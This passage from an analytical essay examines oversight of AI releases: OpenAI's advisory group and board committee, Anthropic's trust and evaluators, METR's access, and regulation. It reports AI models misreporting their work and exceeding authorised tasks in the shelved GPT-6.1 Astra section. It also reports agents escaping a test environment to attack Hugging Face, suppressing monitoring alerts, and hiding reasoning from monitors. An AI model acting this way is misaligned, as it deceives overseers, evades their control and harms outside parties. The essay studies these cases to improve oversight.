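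OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks of that capability. For a "Critical" model, this requirement starts during development. These promises may strengthen a recommendation against release, because leaders who rejected the recommendation would have to explain how they were keeping the promises. But the same leaders decide whether the remaining risk is small enough.

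In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said that the group was chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, and that its leadership rotated with one-year terms. Rotation was meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, and it may stop a chair from becoming too comfortable with the company's habits. It also means that a chief executive can wait for a troublesome chair's term to end. Nobody outside would see a dismissal, and the chair might not know whether she lost the post because of a particular recommendation.

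The release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows how the procedure works when everyone ends up agreeing. OpenAI planned to publish the model's weights for anyone to download and modify, so it would not be able to withdraw the model afterwards. Its staff first tested the ordinary version, which did not reach the indicative thresholds for High capability. Because an attacker could retrain a downloaded copy, the staff then retrained the model themselves to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cyberattacks. Outside experts commented on the method, and OpenAI adopted some of their suggestions.

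The Safety Advisory Group reviewed this testing and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had postponed the release in July, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI published the model on 5 August.

The group considered the right danger and had strong evidence about it, unlike Enron's reviewers, whose forms were already ticked. But its conclusion favoured release. The model card, in which OpenAI reported the tests, gives the group's conclusion but not the views of individual members. A release that Altman wanted and the group opposed would be a much better test of the group's influence.

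### Who supplies the evidence

The group relies on other staff to run the tests. Under the 2023 version of the framework, the Preparedness team was mainly responsible for them and sent the group regular reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team the month before. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

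The dispute matters because a chief executive can weaken an advisory group without changing its members or powers. If he broke up the team that tests for catastrophic risks and moved the testers to product teams, the group's evidence would come from people whose managers wanted the product to ship. He might also have a good reason for the change, since testers who work beside the developers may learn of problems earlier.

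More basically, it is unclear when staff must consult the group at all. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety reviews at each stage from research to public release, and says that staff "may" review their determinations with the group. Optional review is sensible for minor decisions, but it gives someone the power to decide which decisions are minor, and OpenAI has had disputes over that kind of power before.

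### Disputes over GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

Before it created the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor, which was building OpenAI's models into its own products. The board had members from both companies, and neither chief executive could dismiss the other company's members. On paper, this made it more like the arrangement for the Thor missiles than an internal committee.

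The best-known disputes were about whether a release needed the safety board's approval and whether the board had given it. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. The following year Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the safety board's approval. She checked with the company's top lawyer, who told her he had not said that.

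In the remaining case, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the safety board, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test involved an OpenAI model, then acknowledged that it had included an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not reviewed beforehand. Separate superiors did not help here because each company could give users access to the model by itself, with no equivalent of the physical lock that an American officer at a Thor base had.

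Nobody in these accounts pressed a safety board member to approve anything. If the chief executive can classify a model as a minor update, or tell colleagues that the lawyers have done so, he doesn't need to overcome the keyholder's objections. A clear written rule about which releases need approval would help, especially if the keyholder applied it, as Anthropic's officer does.

This history calls for caution, partly because some of the people who describe it were on the losing side of a bitter conflict. Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. A law firm that investigated for the new board also concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The disputed releases may all have been safe. Even so, directors cannot rely on an approval if they have to ask for the paperwork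 to find out whether the approval was given.

### Time and resources

Reviewers at OpenAI also complained that they had too little time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the catastrophic-risk testing of GPT-4o into a single week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. When the launch date is fixed, the reviewer has to find a convincing reason to stop the launch before the time for testing runs out.

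Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 over a long-running disagreement with its leaders about the company's priorities. He had jointly led the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, to which OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time. When he left, Leike wrote that his team had often struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that he agreed OpenAI had much more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

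Leike was a research leader whose approval was not required for releases, so his case is weak evidence of how OpenAI treated people who objected to a particular release. His position was closer to that of NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident, whose funding came from the programmes they served. A company can keep a safety team small or slow without rejecting its advice. His resignation made the disagreement public, which an ordinary budget dispute would not have done.

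### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision is the clearest public case so far of an AI company holding back a finished product after its own safety tests.

In tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users about its work. These faults were especially serious because OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex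 tasks with less human help.

The decision was a real setback for OpenAI, which had expected to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The company announced the change just before its annual conference for software developers. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for the decision, as evidence that the company takes its duty to limit harm seriously.

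Whether the decision is also evidence of a second key depends on what Altman wanted. If he wanted to release the model and the safety staff stopped him, they had something close to a veto, whatever the framework called it. If he had already decided to hold it back, they may have had no more power than any other advisers. OpenAI announced the decision as the company's, and Rai's account also attributes it to the company, without describing Altman's position or any recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

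A calculation shows how much this gap matters. Suppose an observer initially thinks OpenAI's reviewers are equally likely to be independent or under Altman's control. If Altman wanted a bad release, independent reviewers would stop it 80 per cent of the time and controlled ones 20 per cent. If he didn't want it, it would not happen either way. Let w be the chance that he wanted it. The probability that the release is shelved is then 0.8w + (1 − w) with independent reviewers and 0.2w + (1 − w) with controlled ones.

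If the chief executive was certain to have wanted the release, learning that it was shelved should raise the observer's confidence in the reviewers' independence from 50 to 80 per cent. If there was an even chance that he wanted it, confidence should rise only to 60 per cent. If the chance was one in ten, confidence should rise to about 52 per cent, so the observer has learned almost nothing about the reviewers.

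There are reasons to put w fairly low. Earlier that month Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. OpenAI was also facing scrutiny after its experimental models gained access to other organisations' computers, including an Australian health database. A chief executive who cared only about the company's reputation might have held back a model that exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done.

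Altman's public position could have influenced the reviewers. The employee in Prendergast's model reports what she thinks her boss believes, and she does the same when the boss is worried. A reviewer who had heard Altman call for caution might have expected an unfavourable report to please him. Her finding could still be correct, and the faults described suggest it was, but it would not show that she would report the same finding to a chief executive who was impatient to launch.

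It is also possible that Altman wanted the release until he saw the results. In that case the safety staff made a difference by persuading him, as Comey may have persuaded President Bush. Good advice to a leader who listens can prevent as much harm as a veto. A veto would prevent more only if the leader had stopped listening, or when holding back a model was much less popular.

A dated record of recommendations and decisions would settle much of this, and OpenAI could publish one without revealing anything dangerous about the model. If the record showed that the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release before Altman gave an opinion, and that he objected and then yielded, the shelving would give outsiders strong evidence that internal reviewers can stop him.

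### Harm before a release

Even a perfect veto over releases would not have prevented OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026. In July, agents running on experimental models escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI had not released these models, so no launch had yet come up for approval.

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and went ahead with testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

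No court has ruled on these allegations. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

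The allegation about internal policies, if true, raises a different problem from a chief executive overruling his safety officer. People running tests may never ask for approval, or may rely on an approval given for conditions that no longer hold. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Even a safety officer with a complete veto over testing would not have known there was anything to stop.

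OpenAI has since argued for checks at an earlier stage. On the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI regards a full safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as a goal.

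Such a document would give a reviewer something definite to examine, but it would be a second key only if training had to stop until someone other than the training's manager accepted the argument. Anthropic's officer already has a duty to approve relevant development decisions, so on paper her role covers more than releases. But a training run can last for weeks and change along the way, so one approval at the start covers less than an approval to launch a missile does.

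The models may also mislead the officer. California's complaint refers to an October 2026 OpenAI report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, relaying an Axios report, describes employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who worry that some advanced models hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. Some of these employees question whether their companies can safely release the most capable systems.

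An officer in this position is poorly informed, like a keyholder who sees only what her superior shows her, but the chief executive may be just as badly informed. Giving her a different superior would not help with that. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and analyse the logs for dangerous behaviour by people and AI systems. It also accepts that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, reviewers must consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

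### Whether the officer should be inside the company

The companies' best argument for internal officers is that they have access to a model during training. Dangers may appear early, and an employee can see the failed experiments, question the engineers and ask for another test the same day. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, in-house evaluation lets developers find weaknesses during training and improve their safeguards before release. OpenAI uses automated tests and expert reviews, and Google DeepMind employs specialist teams that try to break its models' safeguards.

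Internal officers may also have more expertise, since few people know how to test the most advanced models and many of them work for the developers. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing a developer's whole risk assessment from outside. An outsider without enough expertise might approve a dangerous model because its test results looked impressive, or block a safe one because an unfamiliar result looked alarming.

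Speed is a weaker reason to rely on an internal officer for releases than for emergencies. An officer who can halt a test within minutes is useful when an agent has escaped, and waiting for an outside body could make things worse. But a company deciding whether to launch a model is rarely in that position. It may lose sales or its lead over a competitor by waiting two weeks, but it can still launch the model if the review goes well. It can't take back the weights of a dangerous model once it has published them.

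Critics object that the decision still belongs to the company that profits from it, however well informed the officers are. Jackson thinks that OpenAI was probably right about GPT-6.1 Astra but that a private company should not be responsible for such a choice. The public had no say in the standard OpenAI applied, and would have had none if OpenAI had lowered it. A good decision by one company also does not stop another from releasing a similar model.

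Anthropic agrees with part of this. It writes in its policy that the best arrangement in the end would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and judge whether each one's safety argument is adequate. OpenAI has moved a little way in the same direction. In November 2026 it began a pilot with assessors from four outside organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. So the two sides disagree less about whether outsiders should have a role than about how much to trust the companies' own decisions until outsiders have real power.

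The arguments for access and expertise support having an officer who works inside the company, but they don't require the chief executive to have the power to choose her, set her pay or dismiss her. She could work with the same engineers and read the same test results while someone else held those powers. The chief executive might then tell her less, as he does with the independent board in Adams and Ferreira's model. A rule giving her direct access to the test results and requiring her approval before the launch would limit how much he gained by withholding information from her.

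## Boards, evaluators and auditors as second keys over AI releases

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already holds a second key, because it sits above the chief executive and can stop a release. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Trustees, outside evaluators and regulators don't report to the chief executive either, but most of them can only influence a release or respond to it afterwards.

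### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Sam Altman was at first one of the four directors who led the committee, which the board created in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair.

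In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and agreed not to object in return for promises. The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) preserves the committee's "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

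The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, though he may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. Fortune (2025) described this promise as central to the agreements. Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it.

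The committee has used its power. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Kolter testified that it had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice. He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and reports that Kolter said the committee had met no pushback.

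This is better evidence of a working second key than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because Kolter described the committee asking for a delay and the company complying. But he was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed or why. Because the company didn't resist, his account also doesn't show what would happen if Altman badly wanted to go ahead with a release.

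The committee's members are less independent than its powers suggest. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain found that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman sits on both boards. The California agreement names Kolter as the committee's first chair but doesn't protect his tenure, so Altman and other company directors are presumably among those who could replace him. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

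The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI appears to have met the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked for the US government's AI testing centre. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the committee and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

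In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If Altman is less worried than Christiano, the absorption rule would not cover Christiano, and his vote could rule out releases that the others would accept, though the rest of the committee could presumably outvote him.

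The nonprofit also has money at stake. It received about 26 per cent of the company, a share worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its directors may not weigh that value when they judge a model's safety, but they know that halting an important release could shrink the nonprofit's fund for curing diseases.

The committee's biggest problem may be its limited access to information. Its members work part-time, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee therefore probably depends on reports from the people it is checking. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI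 knows whether the committee heard about this. California's lawsuit over the attack names both the company and the foundation that oversees it as defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI also has not published the contract that creates the approval right or explained which actions count as matters of "safety and security". The disputes over GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were about whether releases needed approval, and a vague contract could lead to another.

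### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A committee with the formal power to overrule a chief executive may still lose if his staff and investors side with him. This happened to OpenAI's board in November 2023, even though the nonprofit it governed had complete legal control over the company and investors had no vote on the board.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no detailed explanation. Investors pressed them over the weekend to take him back. Microsoft offered him a job and was willing to hire colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed it too. Many employees also had money at risk, because they were about to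 sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

By the night of 21 November the directors had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board. A law firm later investigated and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion in dismissing him, but that his conduct had not required it.

So the directors had the authority they thought they had, but they could not use it without losing most of the organisation.

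These directors had no permanent successor ready and gave employees little reason to believe them, so a defender of boards could blame how they acted. The directors might have kept more of the staff with a documented safety finding, but the employees would still have had shares to sell and another employer willing to take them.

The episode is weaker evidence about a veto over a single release, because a veto harms everyone much less than a dismissal does. Suppose directors think a release has a 5 per cent chance of doing 400 units of harm, so the expected harm is 20. If dismissing the chief executive would do 100 units of harm and delaying the release by a month would do 2, they should delay the release but not dismiss him. Directors whose only power was dismissal would have to let the release go ahead. The committee avoids this problem because it can halt a release. Still, halting the company's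 most important model for a year, just before a share sale, might unite the same employees and investors against the committee.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, lets outside trustees who hold no shares in the company elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow in stages until it covered a majority of the board. The trustees serve short terms and choose their own successors, so the chief executive can't appoint or dismiss them.

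This makes the trustees more independent of him than the committee at OpenAI is of Altman, but they are much further removed from release decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk assessments. To stop a release, the trustees would have to learn about it in time and then persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. A majority of the board would then have to tell the chief executive to wait. If he refused, the board could dismiss him, but it would risk the kind of backlash that OpenAI's directors faced when they dismissed Altman.

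A united board could do this within a day, and a worried call from one director might delay a launch. But the trustees hold no key themselves, and they did not choose all their directors for knowledge of AI safety. For example, in 2025 they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

The trust is better suited to preventing years of recklessness than one bad release. Directors influence who runs the company and how it pays its managers, and the board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the trust chose directors who cared about the policy, a chief executive would find it harder to weaken the safety officer's role. Intervening after a release can also help when customers use a model through Anthropic's own servers, because the company can withdraw the model.

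A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this safeguard because the arrangement was experimental. But employees and investors both own shares, so a coalition like the one that restored Altman could lawfully change the trust if it were large enough.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving access like an employee's. OpenAI started its pilot with four outside organisations the following month.

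METR's six staff members have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR as the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier can publish without permission but see less than METR does.

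None of this lets METR block a release, but METR can publish unwelcome criticism of Anthropic, as it did before this arrangement began. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR then prepared an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used this power to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help competitors.

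METR's staff had seen the redacted evidence, so they could still form a judgement, but the redactions make it harder for anyone else to check that judgement. METR could at least tell readers that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it. A reader who trusts METR therefore loses fairly little, but one who suspects that it has grown too close to Anthropic can't settle the question by reading the report.

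That suspicion is reasonable, because the company chooses its evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions researchers' concern that AI laboratories have too much influence over outside reviews. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Even so, an evaluator that needs access for its main work could lose that access by annoying the company that grants it.

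An experiment with pollution auditors suggests that it matters who auditors answer to. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

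AI companies could adopt some of this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose each evaluator. Random assignment would be harder, since few organisations can do the evaluations. Rechecking would be harder still, because a smoke measurement can be checked with a second instrument, but two careful evaluators may disagree about a model without either having made a mistake.

The team's size is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Krell replies that those banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. John Strand, who owns another security firm, credits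 Anthropic for granting the access voluntarily and hopes other developers will do the same.

Suppose six people have time to examine one decision in ten, chosen at random. If a single release is dangerous, they have a 10 per cent chance of examining it. If the company has taken the same shortcut in ten decisions, they have about a 65 per cent chance of examining at least one of them. A small team is therefore much better at discovering repeated shortcuts than at catching one bad release. It can improve its chances by concentrating on the most capable models, as long as it hears about them early enough.

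Anthropic could make the evaluators more useful without giving them a veto, by promising not to release a major new model until METR has published its assessment. The chief executive could still release the model over METR's objections, but directors, customers and regulators would have read them first.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor or evaluator and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

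An external auditor under the accord is more like METR than like a keyholder, since a company that ignored the auditor's findings would break a public promise but no law. The board committee could become a second key if a company gave it the power to halt releases and kept the chief executive off it. OpenAI's committee already had that power before the attorneys general became involved, but the nonprofit must now notify California's attorney general before making any material change to it. A voluntary accord can't give another company's committee that protection. A chief executive or founder who controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, can also replace the directors on the committee.

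By December 2026, OpenAI had a committee that could halt a release, METR had published an assessment from inside Anthropic, and OpenAI was trying out assessors of its own. US federal testing of models before release was still voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Approval before release and penalties afterwards

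Neither the United States nor the European Union requires an AI company to get a regulator's approval before it releases a general-purpose model. Their laws rely mainly on audits, investigations and penalties, which may change what a company does next but leave the release decision with the company.

The European Commission has the strongest government power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and appoint independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Developers who have signed the EU's code of practice send the Commission a safety report when they release a major model, but they don't have to wait for a reply.

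The Commission has the independence from the chief executive that the trust and METR lack. The company did not choose it, cannot dismiss it and cannot refuse it information without risking a fine. But it will usually act after a release, and only within the EU. Withdrawing a model won't remove copies of its weights that people have already downloaded.

The power to close a market may deter companies more than the fines. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion expects to gain €2 billion by releasing a model before its safeguards are ready. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion, so the company would still gain €500 million even if it were certain to pay. But if a fifth of its sales are in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it €10 billion in revenue.

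American states have concentrated on auditors. Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers from 2028. Audits make it harder for a company to misrepresent its safety work, and they may uncover problems that its board never heard about. They are less suited to stopping a release, because a company that releases a model every six weeks would release eight or nine between annual audits.

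California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct, which would help address the risk that companies pick lenient auditors. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits, which would reward approval before release without requiring it. The bill might also lead the organisations to compete for developers by making certification easier, much as Gujarat's auditors had reason to please the factories they audited.

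OpenAI told California's governor in October 2026 that it supported annual independent audits and a requirement for effective shutdown controls. The state sued the company less than a month later. California is seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 or so alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A different way of counting could make the total much larger. The court order matters more because it could impose conditions on future testing. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

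Penalties after a release have an advantage over approval before it, because an investigator can study what a model did, while a keyholder has to predict it. Penalties may be the better system where the damage is limited and the company can pay for it, since they don't delay releases. They fail when the harm is irreversible or too large for any company to compensate for.

The table sets out who controls each of the four best-established bodies and what each can do.

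| Body | Power over a release | Who chooses it | Who can end its role | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt it | The nonprofit's board | The board can presumably replace members, but can't end the agreement without California's consent | Its chair sees what the company's board sees |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None directly, but it elects directors | The existing trustees | A large supermajority of shareholders | Mostly what the company and its directors report |
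| METR's team at Anthropic | Can only publish its assessment | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic | Nearly as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| European Commission | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, usually after release | EU governments and the European Parliament | Only a change in EU law | Whatever it has the time and expertise to demand |

### Delay and expertise

Companies have two good reasons to resist giving any of these outsiders a veto. An outsider gains nothing from a useful model and may be blamed for a harmful one, so she has a strong incentive to ask for more time. A careful company might also lose its lead to a less careful competitor while it waits.

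Kolter's testimony is mildly reassuring because his committee delayed models several times and OpenAI was still among the leading developers in 2026. Evaluators inside a company can also begin during training instead of waiting for a finished product. A law that applied to every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage within its own market, but not against developers elsewhere.

It would also help to let the company release a model unless the outside reviewer objected within, say, 14 days. This would prevent an indecisive reviewer from blocking a model by doing nothing, but the company could use up the time by sending the evidence late. The 14 days should therefore start only when the reviewer confirms that she has what she needs.

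The second reason is that outsiders may not know enough. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The experts also tend to know one another. Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research group that METR grew out of and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust before he joined OpenAI's committee. People with this kind of experience understand the models well, but they are few and often have friends at the companies they oversee.

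An outsider doesn't have to know as much as the developers to be useful. METR didn't have to prove that the model was dangerous to see that Anthropic's argument in the risk report was inadequate. Kolter's committee delayed releases just by asking for more data. In both cases, the company had to supply a better argument, and the outsider only had to judge whether it was good enough.

This works less well when nobody knows the answer. In its November assessment, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. If a company may release a model unless an outsider can show that it is dangerous, uncertainty will favour release, as it favoured launch on the night before Challenger flew. OpenAI's committee can put the burden of proof on the company by withholding approval until the evidence is good enough,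 whereas METR can only write that it is unsure.
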